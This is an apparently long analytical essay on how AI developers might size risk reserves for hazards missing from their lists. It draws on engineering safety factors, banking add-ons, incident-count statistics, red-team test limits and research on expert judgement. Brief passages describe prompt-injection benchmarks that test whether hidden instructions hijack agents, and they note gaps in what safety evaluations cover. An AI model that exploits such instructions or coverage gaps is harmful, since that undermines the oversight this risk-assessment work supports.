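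The 5.7 per cent loading is equivalent to a factor of 1.057, far below the 2 to 10 that NASA suggests for a new system. Insurers can defend a smaller figure because they have long records for similar policies and hold separate capital against very bad years. An AI developer has neither a long record nor a way of paying for a catastrophe afterwards.

### Banks' capital for risks outside the formula

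International banking rules take a cruder approach. Banks use a standard formula to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses on the assets they trade. The formula does not capture the risks of some contracts well. Examples from the Saudi central bank, SAMA, include contracts whose value depends on the weather, natural disasters or how long people live. For such contracts, the Basel rules published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) require a "residual risk add-on". Here "residual" means risk outside the main formula, not risk that remains after safeguards.

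The bank adds up the face value of the contracts and multiplies it by 1 per cent if they depend on something exotic, or by 0.1 per cent if they carry other residual risks. With $500 million of weather contracts and $2 billion in the second group, it would need

$500 million × 1% + $2 billion × 0.1% = $7 million

of extra capital. The bank estimates no probabilities, so it cannot lower the charge by producing a more favourable model. It can leave out a contract that another one matches exactly, but it cannot offset contracts that match only roughly, because the rule uses gross amounts. The add-on comes on top of all other requirements, and the bank cannot use it to reduce them. These features would protect a developer's reserve from much of the pressure to spend it.

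A supervisor can check whether a bank has classified its contracts and done the multiplication correctly, but this does not show whether 1 per cent is the right charge for an exotic risk. The add-on also applies only to contracts that someone has recognised as unusual, so a danger hidden in an ordinary contract would attract no charge.

### Nuclear regulators' use of barriers

Nuclear engineers call the problem of missing scenarios "completeness uncertainty". Analysts know about some of these scenarios but have left them out, as early studies often did with fires and earthquakes. They can add these to the model or show with a cautious calculation that they matter little. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does not normally ask for a numerical estimate of the risk from scenarios that nobody has identified. It relies instead on spare strength in the design and on "defence in depth",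 a series of barriers, each intended to hold even if others fail.

Youngblood and Dezfuli explain part of the reasoning. Nobody can guarantee that a component will rarely fail, because it may have an undiscovered flaw, go without maintenance or face conditions its designers did not expect. The NRC therefore requires safety systems to tolerate failures. An inspector can check that a second pump exists and works without knowing what might disable the first.

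At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators misread the state of the reactor, partly because the control room lacked adequate instruments. The *Reactor Safety Study* had left that factor out of its calculation. About half the core melted, but the containment building kept in almost all of the radioactive material. Chernobyl had no comparable containment, and its accident spread radioactive material across Europe. One event can also disable several barriers at once. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami flooded most of the backup generators and much of the electrical equipment that several reactors relied on.

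Defence in depth gives no estimate of the remaining risk, so it cannot show that a plant is within a limit on total risk. But calculated totals can be too low. When the NRC told every American nuclear plant to examine its vulnerability to severe accidents, it set no official target for the results, but Youngblood and Dezfuli report that most plants produced figures comfortably within the target they believed the NRC had in mind. They also observe that analysts tend to put less effort into modelling once the answer looks good enough. Analysts are then less likely to find a scenario that would spoil a good result.

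### Whether the ratios apply to AI

The developer in the earlier example held back 2 of the 10 parts in its risk budget. This is a factor of 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25, which is lower than NASA suggests for any new system. AI companies work with new technology, compete over release dates and scale up their systems faster than they can study them. Under NASA's guidelines, their factor would probably be at least 5, which would leave at most 2 of the 10 parts for all the listed hazards together.

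The other 8 parts should not all be treated as a reserve for unlisted hazards, because NASA's factor also covers known hazards that people misjudged. Engineers knew before the Challenger accident that the seals in the rocket motors could fail in the cold, and before the Columbia accident that foam could damage the spacecraft. Benjamin and colleagues say that both accidents came from underappreciated risks and that tests had removed most of the unknown ones before the first flight. The Shuttle's factor of 5 is therefore evidence for a large safety margin on listed hazards, but provides almost no evidence about unlisted ones. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl are closer to the events a reserve is meant to cover, but they were unexpected routes to a core melt, a harm nuclear engineers had already listed. None of these records includes a wholly new kind of harm, as ozone loss was for the makers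 of CFCs.

Multiplying by the factor also works only if the original estimate is reliable. Benjamin and colleagues restrict their guidelines to full assessments of known risk and exclude any known to omit important sources. AI developers rarely estimate probabilities, and Koessler and colleagues expect the first estimates to cover only a few scenarios, so five times such an estimate could still be far too low.

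Multiplying known risk by a factor assumes that unknown risk rises and falls with it. Benjamin and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that repairs after an accident often protect against other dangers too. After the Columbia accident, for example, astronauts began inspecting the Shuttle in orbit for damage from foam, and the inspections also revealed damage from small meteoroids. They accept that the argument fails for narrow fixes, and many AI safeguards are narrow. Suppose that listed risk is 2 parts in 100,000 and unlisted risk is 8, so the total is 5 times the listed risk. If a filter for questions about biology halves the listed risk, applying the same factor gives a new total of 5 parts, down from 10. But the filter doesn't reduce the unlisted risk, so the true total is 9.

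Rockets and reactors also have fixed functions and failures that are hard to miss. People keep finding new uses for an AI model, some look for harmful ones, and the harm may be gradual or hard to trace to the model. It is also unclear what would count as a flight for an AI model. A model may have hundreds of millions of conversations in its first week, but very few of them test whether it could help cause a catastrophe. If each new model counts as a new system, the margin may never have time to shrink.

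The way these industries protect their allowances may therefore be more useful to AI developers than the figures. A regulator could set the reserve itself, much as NASA requires the unit that imposes a limit to justify the margin. It could also make the reserve grow with a model's number of users and its freedom to act without supervision, just as the Basel charge grows with the size of a bank's contracts. Scaling the reserve this way would require no accident record, but the rate would be as arbitrary as Basel's 1 per cent.

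Developers could also start keeping their own record. For every incident above a modest level of harm, such as $1 million in losses, they could note whether the hazard was on their list when they released the model and, if so, whether they had underestimated it. That would separate unlisted hazards from misjudged ones, which NASA's factor does not. The smaller incidents might still be a poor guide to catastrophes, because a hazard that could kill thousands of people need not cause minor accidents first.

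## Statistical bounds on hazards not yet seen

A developer with a good record of incidents could also use it to estimate how likely the next incident is to be of a kind nobody has recorded. Even a record with no accidents limits how high the risk can plausibly be. Neither calculation requires naming the missing hazard, but both need more and better data than AI developers have.

### Counting the categories seen once

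Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the basic estimate during their wartime work on German Enigma ciphers, as *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) recounts. It concerns the missing mass, which is the probability that the next observation belongs to a category not seen so far:

missing mass ≈ categories seen exactly once ÷ number of observations.

Suppose a developer sorts 2,000 incidents into categories and finds that 14 categories contain only one incident each. The estimated share of future incidents of a new kind is then 14 ÷ 2,000 = 0.7 per cent, or about 1 in 143.

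This works because an incident removed at random from the 2,000 can stand in for the next one to arrive. There is a 0.7 per cent chance that the removed incident is one of the 14 one-offs, in which case none of the other 1,999 is of the same kind. On average, the estimate is slightly too high, by at most 1 in 2,000 here.

An estimate that is right on average can still be far off in a particular case. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a bound that David McAllester and Luis Ortiz published in 2003. For N observations, the error is, with probability at least 1 − γ, no more than

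1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) ÷ N).

With 2,000 incidents and 95 per cent confidence (γ = 0.05), this comes to 11.4 percentage points. The missing mass could therefore be as high as 12.1 per cent, about 17 times the estimate. The developer would need about 257,000 incidents to get the error below one point.

The bound is this wide because it holds for any number of categories, however common or rare each one is. It still assumes that the observations are independent and that the probabilities behind them stay the same. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that, without further assumptions about how common the categories are, the ratio of the estimate to the true missing mass need not approach 1, even in very large samples. An error of half a percentage point matters much more when the missing mass is 0.7 per cent than when it is 20 per cent.

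### Uses in software and AI

The closest existing application to a release decision comes from software testing. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) treats each report from a test user as an observation and each defect as a category. The share of reports describing a defect that was reported only once estimates how often users will run into a defect that testing missed. This estimate weights each missed defect, whether on the sign-in screen or in an obscure menu, by how many people encounter it, which a simple count of remaining bugs would not do.

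They tested the method on simulated populations, because real bug archives don't record how many users met each defect. With 20 equally common defects and 50 reports, the average estimate was 8.1 per cent and the true figure 7.7 per cent. They call the estimate a conservative upper bound, but it is conservative only on average. It was below the true value in 43 per cent of those simulations, so a developer with a single set of reports could easily understate the risk.

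AI researchers have mostly applied these estimators to the output of models. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) deals with very small samples, such as 15 answers of which three appear only once, where the basic estimate is 20 per cent. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a smoothed version to estimate how much of a model's knowledge has not yet appeared in its output, extrapolating from 100,000 queries to 10 million. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea from situations missing from a system's data to those too scarce in the data for the system to handle reliably. In principle, a developer could use such methods to judge whether its testers have seen most of what a model can do. But researchers cannot sample catastrophes the way they can sample a fixed model's output, by querying it as often as they like.

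A related method, capture-recapture, estimates how many items are missing by comparing independent lists. If one team finds 40 hazards, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists, the second team has found half of the first team's hazards. Its 30 are therefore probably about half of all the hazards, which suggests a total of 60. The teams have found 50 between them, so about 10 are missing.

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) adapts this method to incomplete logs of AI agents' actions and sets out six conditions for using it. One danger is that the lists may not be independent. If two hazard teams read the same papers, their lists will overlap too much, and the estimate of what both teams missed will be too low.

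### What incident records leave out

The developer's estimate of 0.7 per cent depends on how it drew its categories. If it merged the 14 one-off categories into larger ones, the estimate would fall to zero for the same incidents. If it divided fraud, privacy breaches and other common incidents more finely, it might have 200 one-off categories and an estimate of 10 per cent. A company that wanted a small reserve could get one by choosing broad categories.

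Duplicate records also distort the estimate. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the OECD's incident monitor can split one incident across several entries when news coverage continues for months, while the AI Incident Database sometimes groups related events under one title. If half of the 14 one-off incidents were each recorded twice, the estimate would fall to 7 ÷ 2,007, or 0.35 per cent.

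Many incidents never enter a database. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, warns that the databases depend on media coverage and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, gets its largest block of records from a single research site and says that its counts do not show how common such failures are. New kinds of harm may be especially likely to go unrecorded, since a journalist has to recognise that AI was involved, and these omissions would make the estimate too low.

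The probabilities also change with each new model. No record from before OpenAI's Astra could include an attack that required Astra's hacking ability. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas accept a similar limit for software, describing their estimate as a snapshot of the program's current state.

Even a perfect estimate of the share of incidents that will be of a new kind would not give the size of a reserve, because it does not measure their severity. If the developer expects 1,000 incidents next year, 0.7 per cent means seven of a new kind. They might all be trivial, or one might kill thousands of people. To fit within the reserve of 2 in 100,000 from the earlier example, each of the seven would need a chance of being catastrophic below about 3 in a million. The incident record could not support a figure that low. Some catalogues also leave out known differences in severity. The Agent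 Incident Registry, for example, gives a whole malware campaign one record, however many victims it had.

A hazard that has not yet been seen may already be listed. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) divides possible AI catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but that have not happened, and those that nobody has imagined. The missing mass combines the last two, so it includes, for example, an attack with a new AI-designed virus, even though nearly every framework lists biological weapons.

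### What a clean record can show

Severe AI harms may be so rare that there are no incidents to sort. A simpler calculation, the rule of three, applies when an event has never happened. If the event has probability p in each trial, the probability of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. That falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, so

95 per cent upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ n.

The rule of three is standard in medicine. If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial develops liver failure, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulators expect companies to use the rule for side effects that did not appear in their trials. The bound is reliable only if the researchers searched thoroughly for the side effect, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly researchers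 looked when they report finding nothing.

For AI, the rule has the great advantage that it needs no list of hazards. If the event is "any severe harm", a clean record limits listed and unlisted risk together. But the record has to be extremely long. To support a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, a developer would need

3 ÷ (1/10,000) = 30,000

system-years without such an event. A limit of 2 in 100,000, the size of the example reserve, would take 150,000. Twenty developers with five clean years each would have 100 system-years between them, enough to support a limit of only 3 per cent a year.

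A developer cannot reach 30,000 years of use by counting every copy of its model. If 30,000 customers use the same model for a year, they all share its flaws, so their experiences are far from independent. Adding years from older models assumes that the new model is no more dangerous than they were.

### Safety tests with no failures

Developers can run tests much faster than they can accumulate years of operation. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the same reasoning to eight sets of test prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the true rate could still be as high as 0.57 per cent, or about 1 in 174. The largest set has 2,100 prompts, which lowers the limit to 1 in 701. These tests work well for common failures, since 299 prompts are enough to detect a 1 per cent rate with 95 per cent confidence. Detecting a rate of 1 in 100,000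 with the same confidence would take about 300,000 prompts.

Those limits assume independent prompts, but test designers often write many versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one version tends to refuse the others. With 25 versions of each request and a correlation of 0.1 between the answers, 520 prompts give about as much information as 153 independent ones by Kaur's approximation, which raises the limit to roughly 2 per cent.

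Developers also report clean results in ways that make the calculation impossible. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined one selected result from each of several companies. OpenAI's came from repeated runs of a single task, Anthropic's was a count of tasks with 30 attempts at each, and Google's was based on 5 to 30 attempts, depending on the task. None of these counts can simply be used as n in the rule of three.

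A clean result also applies only to what the test covers. InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 tests, checks whether hidden instructions in a document or web page can hijack an AI agent. The Agent Incident Registry classifies agent failures into twelve areas and found that these tests covered only three. A perfect score would therefore be no evidence about the other nine, or about any area missing from the classification.

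Skilled testers can learn much more from each attempt. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an expert campaign succeeds against a dangerous model 90 per cent of the time and against an acceptable one 10 per cent of the time. If one such campaign fails, the result is as strong as that of about 4,400 ordinary prompts that reveal no hazard. But to measure the 90 per cent rate, the developer must try the campaign on a model known to have the dangerous ability, and nobody can prepare such a model for an ability that nobody has thought of.

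### Forecasting rare behaviour

A developer can sometimes predict a failure before seeing one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that a query produces a dangerous answer, including for queries the model nearly always refuses. They found that the highest such probability in a set of queries rises fairly predictably as the set grows.

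In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 queries succeeds 1 time in 10⁶, and the riskiest of 1,000 succeeds 1 time in 10⁴. The exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest of 10,000 will succeed about 1 time in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 time in 60. Jones and colleagues fit this pattern to the ten riskiest queries in the test set.

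They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. From a sample of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest probability that any single query among 10,000 to 90,000 would elicit the instructions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and too low 34 per cent of the time. A simpler method, which extrapolated from the whole distribution instead of its extreme end, was too low 72 per cent of the time.

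*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies a similar approach to 309 harmful requests, each reworded 25 times. It uses 30 per cent of the resulting 7,725 queries to forecast the worst risks among the rest.

These results are useful for listed hazards, because a model tested on a few thousand queries may go on to answer billions. They are much less useful for unlisted hazards, because the researchers had to specify the dangerous behaviour before they could measure its probability. Jones and colleagues also assume that users' queries come from the same distribution as the test queries.

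### When the safety argument may be wrong

Developers can also start from the possibility that their own risk estimate is wrong. An expert who calculates the probability of a disaster is really giving its probability if the calculation is sound, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out. The overall probability has two parts:

overall risk = (stated risk × confidence in the argument) + (risk if the argument fails × doubt about the argument).

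In their example, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The possibility of a flaw therefore adds a risk of 1 in a million, which makes the overall risk about a thousand times the stated one. The assumed chance of a flaw is not excessive. They cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

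A careful calculation can still be badly wrong if it leaves something out. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model had left out the contribution of lithium-7. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

Ord and colleagues agree that a flawed argument can generally overstate a risk as easily as understate it, but a stated risk of 1 in a billion could be too low by far more than it could be too high. They also answer the objection that some doubt always remains, so no activity could ever be judged safe enough. Their reply is that independent arguments can reduce the doubt. The safety report for the Large Hadron Collider, for instance, gave three: any black holes the collider made would evaporate, stable ones would probably be unable to lose their electric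 charge, and any neutral, stable ones that could destroy the Earth quickly would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. All three arguments would have to fail before the collider could be dangerous in this way.

The effect is large at the levels of risk an AI developer might claim. Say the developer puts its total risk at 1 in 100,000 a year, is 95 per cent confident in its argument, and thinks the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if the argument failed (all invented figures). The overall risk is

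0.95 × 1/100,000 + 0.05 × 1/1,000 ≈ 6 in 100,000.

Most of that total comes from the 5 per cent doubt. If the developer halved its stated risk, the total would fall only to about 5.5 in 100,000, whereas halving the doubt would reduce it to 3.5 in 100,000.

But 95 per cent confidence is difficult to achieve. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) studied part of an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks. This part had seven components, all of which had to hold. Being 95 per cent confident in all seven together would require 99.3 per cent confidence in each, assuming that they were independent. If a developer had only 95 per cent confidence in each, its confidence in all seven would be 70 per cent. With the other figures unchanged, the overall risk would then be about 31 in 100,000, three times the entire risk budget in the earlier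 example.

Operating experience reduces the doubt only slowly. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini consider a safety claim of at most 1 failure in 100,000 missions, held with 80 per cent confidence, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*. Allowing for the worst case, 1,000 missions without an accident would justify a limit of 1 failure in 10,000, still ten times the rate originally claimed. They suggest that companies and regulators study how often past safety claims were wrong, and by how much. The comparisons of predicted and observed accident rates for rockets and reactors are a start on this work.

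Disagreement between independent estimates can also show how much doubt is reasonable. *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* (Hatfield, 2022) tested two methods that allow for some measurements being wrong in unknown ways. In three case studies, the methods raised the estimated probability of extreme values by many orders of magnitude. Their estimates usually differed by a factor of about ten, which is modest for such small probabilities. AI developers could compare risk estimates from several teams in the same way, but agreement between teams that used the same list of hazards would not show that the list was complete.

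Like NASA's factor, the second part of the formula covers mistakes about listed hazards as well as omissions, so only the share due to omissions belongs in a reserve. If omissions were the only source of doubt, the developer would need to be at least 98 per cent confident in its list for a reserve of 2 in 100,000 to be enough. That calculation relies on the invented 1 in 1,000 for the risk if the list is wrong. Ord and colleagues call this risk the hardest number in the formula to estimate, and it cannot be read from test results.

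### Whether an undiscovered hazard has a probability

Some engineers reject such numbers altogether. Wortman and Kee (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Reactor Safety*, describe an emergency shutdown at a Texas nuclear plant in 1995. Three of the reactor's 57 control rods stopped just short of the bottom, although they had passed a test after the last refuelling. Investigators found that fuel assemblies of a new design became prone to buckling after exposure to radiation, which no one had expected in that type of reactor. The reactor still shut down safely because its design had enough spare capacity.

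Wortman and Kee argue that no one could have given this failure a probability beforehand. In probability theory, analysts can calculate the chance of an event only if they can describe it with the information they have. They cannot describe an undiscovered failure mode, and they can never be sure that none remains. Wortman and Kee conclude that risk calculations are always too optimistic, and that engineers should rely on safety margins and defence in depth. Carpenter and colleagues similarly argue that probabilities lose much of their meaning for AI if nobody can list the possible catastrophes.

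The argument is convincing for a particular undiscovered hazard, but weaker for an outcome such as "AI systems kill more than 1,000 people this year", which anyone can describe without knowing the cause. The rule of three requires only a count of such outcomes, and the Good-Turing estimate requires no description of the new categories. Both, however, assume that future observations come from the same distribution as past ones. A developer releasing a more capable model has to judge how far that assumption still holds, and cannot determine this from the record of earlier models alone.

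## Expert judgement about the unlisted remainder

A developer without a usable record can still ask experts how much of its total risk comes from hazards not on its list. Psychologists have studied this kind of question since the 1970s, mostly by asking about cars and hospital patients. They found that people give "everything else" a much smaller share when it is a single category than when it is split into named parts.

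### A fault tree with missing branches

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), used a diagram of the reasons a car might not start. It had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief such as vandalism, plus a seventh for "all other problems".

The same researchers describe the procedure in a later chapter, *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980). They showed the full diagram to 93 people and asked how many of every 100 starting failures each branch would cause. Another 29 students saw a version without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. The researchers told everyone in the instructions that the named branches probably did not cover all possibilities.

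People who saw the full diagram attributed 39 of every 100 failures to starting, ignition and mischief, and 8 to "all other problems". Students who did not see those three branches should therefore have put about 47 under "all other problems", but they put only 14 there. They moved about 6 of the 39 failures to that category and spread the rest over the battery, fuel and engine branches. Students who did not see the battery, fuel and engine branches should have put 61 under "all other problems" but put only 23.

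The researchers repeated the study with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years' experience. Judging by the 13 who saw the full diagram, the 16 who saw a shortened one should have put 44 failures in the remainder, but they put 22. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. This seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41 per cent of the missing failures to the remainder, compared with 16 and 28 per cent for the two student groups. However, the groups of mechanics were small.

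In a second experiment, people who saw a shortened diagram also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start. If the same is true of AI, a short list of hazards could make both the unlisted risk and the total risk look smaller.

These figures show that people's answers depend on the list in front of them. None of the figures is a measured rate of car trouble, so they don't show which list produces the more accurate answers.

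### Competing explanations

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible reasons why people underestimate the problems missing from a fault tree. People may not think of the missing problems (availability). They may be unsure where a problem belongs, and put a faulty ignition switch under "battery" if they see no better place for it (ambiguity). Or they may assume that whoever drew the diagram included everything important (credibility). Credibility is a particular worry for safety frameworks, because a reader could reasonably expect a leading AI company to have listed the most important hazards.

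Expertise seems to help partly. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but they still did not fully adjust for the omissions.

A rival explanation is that people start by giving every category an equal share and then adjust too little. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found this bias towards equal shares when they varied how they divided up the possibilities. A simple version of the idea is

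judged share = k × (1 ÷ number of categories) + (1 − k) × share the evidence supports,

where k, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the pull towards equal shares. With four named hazards and a remainder, an equal share is 20 per cent. An expert whose evidence supported 50 per cent for the remainder would therefore answer too low, and one whose evidence supported 2 per cent would answer too high. Adding six trivial hazards to the list would reduce the equal share to 9 per cent, and the estimate for the remainder would fall with it.

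In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated several earlier experiments on this bias with 603 Americans. In one type of question, people judge either whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week, which suggests two possibilities, or whether the hottest day will be Sunday, which suggests seven. Ding and Feldman mostly confirmed the effect on probability judgements, but it was weaker than in the original study. They found no consistent support for an effect on choices between bets.

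A tendency to give each category an equal share cannot by itself explain the car results. The shortened diagram had four categories, so an equal share was 25 per cent, but the first group of students gave the remainder only 14 per cent. They must also have overlooked or discounted some of what the remainder contained.

### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed a general account of such results. People judge descriptions of events, so the same event can receive different probabilities under different descriptions. Each description has a level of support, which is how strong the evidence for it seems. If exactly one of two hypotheses is true, then

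judged probability of A = support for A ÷ (support for A + support for the alternative).

A broad description such as "other causes" usually has less support than its parts would have in total if someone named them. Naming the parts, which psychologists call unpacking, reminds people of possibilities they had forgotten and draws attention to ones they had neglected. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, express the loss as a weight, w, between 0 and 1:

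support for the remainder = w × total support for its parts.

A medical experiment illustrates the effect. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) gave 59 hospital physicians the case of a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of them divided 100 per cent between gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave the last category 50 per cent on average. The others also had appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease on their list, and gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69 per cent. They gave gastroenteritis 16 per cent on average, compared with 31 per cent in the group with the short list.

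The weight can be estimated from these averages by comparing odds. For the physicians, it is

(50 ÷ 50) ÷ (69 ÷ 31) = 0.45.

The same calculation for the car experiments gives lower weights.

| Group | Remainder as one category | Same possibilities with parts named | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, no starting, ignition or mischief branch | 14% | 47% | 0.19 |
| Students, no battery, fuel or engine branch | 23% | 61% | 0.19 |
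| Mechanics | 22% | 44% | 0.35 |
| Physicians | 50% | 69% | 0.45 |

Suppose a framework has four named hazards and one remainder, and experts attribute 20 per cent of the risk to the remainder. If they discount it as heavily as the physicians did, naming its parts would raise their estimate to about 36 per cent, even though the hazards had not changed. The estimate would rise to 42 per cent with the mechanics' discount and 57 per cent with the students'. These figures extrapolate from judgements about cars and abdominal pain, and they cover only hazards that somebody is able to name.

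The discount may also grow as evidence about the named hazards accumulates. Koehler and colleagues told 115 students and staff about one course a student had taken and asked them to judge the probability that the student was majoring in each of four social sciences. The four probabilities should have added up to 100 per cent, but for all except 7 participants they came to more. The totals were highest for courses such as statistics, which fit all four subjects well. People seem to pay less attention to the alternatives when the possibility they are judging has strong support. If so, a dramatic demonstration of AI hacking could lead experts to discount unlisted hazards further, even though it would not be evidence that those hazards are unlikely.

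Unpacking a category can lower its estimated probability as well as raise it. Wisniewski and colleagues found that naming unrepresentative examples of a category lowered its judged probability, contrary to support theory. People who see only odd examples may judge the whole category by them. An interviewer who illustrated "other AI hazards" with far-fetched scenarios could therefore get a lower figure than one who gave no examples.

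### Toby Ord's estimates

The philosopher Toby Ord gives the best-known estimate of an unlisted remainder. In *The Precipice* (2020), he gives his own probabilities for an existential catastrophe (human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential) in the next hundred years. He intends them only as a guide to the right order of magnitude.

| Source of catastrophe | Chance in the next century |
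|---|---|
| AI that does not share human values | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-caused risks | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-caused risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural risks | 1 in 10,000 |
| **All sources** | **1 in 6** |

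The "other" entry seems to cover hazards that Ord names but discusses only briefly, such as a permanent dystopia or advanced nanotechnology, so the "unforeseen" entry better matches hazards nobody has thought of. He rates unforeseen risks as high as engineered pandemics, a third as high as AI and more than thirty times as high as nuclear war. The entries add up to about 19 per cent, slightly more than the total he gives. Unforeseen risks make up about 18 per cent of that sum, and the "unforeseen" and "other" entries together make up about 28 per cent.

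Ord argues that scientists asked in 1930 to list the existential risks of the next century would have missed most of the ones in his book, including nuclear weapons. He adds that people have not slowed down in discovering or creating new risks, and that humanity's power is still growing quickly. This is a good argument for a substantial remainder, but it does not show why the figure should be 1 in 30 rather than 1 in 10 or 1 in 300. *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk he published in 2024, returns to climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI, but not to the unforeseen risks.

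Another way to estimate the remainder is to subtract known risks from a total, much as Everett and Dezfuli do for rockets. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran a tournament in which participants estimated the probability of human extinction by 2100, overall and from particular causes. Forecasters with strong records gave a median of 1 per cent overall, 0.38 per cent from AI, about 0.07 per cent from nuclear war and 0.01 per cent from engineered pathogens, which leaves roughly half for everything else. The experts' medians were 6 per cent overall and about 4.5 per cent for the same three causes combined, which leaves a quarter. Medians for separate questions need not add up, so these remainders are very rough, but they suggest that subtracting from a total can give a larger remainder than people would state directly.

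An AI developer cannot use any of these shares directly. They concern extinction or something comparably bad over many decades, and Ord's single entry for AI does not separate the hazards that developers list from those they leave out. A permanent seizure of power by a group using AI might fall under his "other" risks instead.

### The catch-all hypothesis

Philosophers of science have a version of the same problem with the catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the stated theories is true. Updating its probability with Bayes' theorem requires its likelihood, the probability of seeing the new evidence if the catch-all is true. Scientists can usually estimate the likelihood of a definite theory from its predictions, but the catch-all includes every theory that nobody has yet thought of, and nobody knows what those theories predict.

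Suppose a hospital's computers fail, and investigators put the chance of a cyberattack at 60 per cent, a model out of control at 30 per cent and something else at 10 per cent. They then find an odd pattern in the logs that would appear in 10 per cent of cyberattacks and 5 per cent of cases of lost control. Let x be the probability of the pattern if the cause is something else. The new probability of "something else" is

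0.10x ÷ (0.60 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.05 + 0.10x).

The answer is about 1 per cent if x is 1 per cent, and 55 per cent if x is 90 per cent. The investigators cannot tell which to believe without some idea of what the something else might be.

Search-and-rescue planners have an easier version of the problem, which Hill (2012), in *Cognition in the woods*, describes. They divide a search area into segments, give each a probability of containing the missing person, and give the rest of the world a probability too. If the person has left the area, searching it will certainly find nothing, so the likelihood is 1. Say the planners start with a 20 per cent chance that he is outside, and the search had a 75 per cent chance of finding him if he was inside. After they find nothing, the chance that he is outside is

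0.20 ÷ (1 − 0.75 × 0.80) = 50 per cent.

If the searchers had started at 5 per cent, their updated figure would be only 17 per cent, and they might keep searching the wrong place. A starting figure that is too low for unlisted AI hazards could cause a similar delay, and there is no equally simple likelihood for correcting it.

Abner Shimony, a philosopher and physicist, proposed in 1970 that scientists should give every seriously proposed theory a starting probability high enough that evidence could establish it, and reserve a substantial share for the catch-all. A new theory's probability comes out of that share. This keeps scientists open to new ideas, but it does not supply the missing likelihood, and a run of discoveries could use up the catch-all just as it could use up a developer's reserve. Wesley Salmon later argued that estimating the likelihood would mean predicting the future course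 of science. He preferred to compare only the stated theories, because the catch-all cancels out of the comparison. A developer could use that method to decide whether cyberattack is riskier than biological weapons, but not to calculate total risk.

More recent work studies people who know that there are possibilities they cannot yet describe. Economists call this awareness of unawareness. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø model such a person as having a belief about how likely they are to discover something they cannot now imagine. They also defend the rule that a discovery should leave the ratios between the old probabilities unchanged. Under this rule, a developer whose estimates for biological weapons, cyberattack and loss of control are in the ratio 3:3:2 should keep that ratio after learning about AI-guided drone swarms.

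In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue that rationality does not generally require this rule, because a new possibility can be relevant to the old ones. Their objection is persuasive for AI. Learning that drone swarms are feasible might make cyberattacks seem more dangerous, since hackers could take over someone else's swarm. The developer would then have to rethink the listed risks as well as the remainder.

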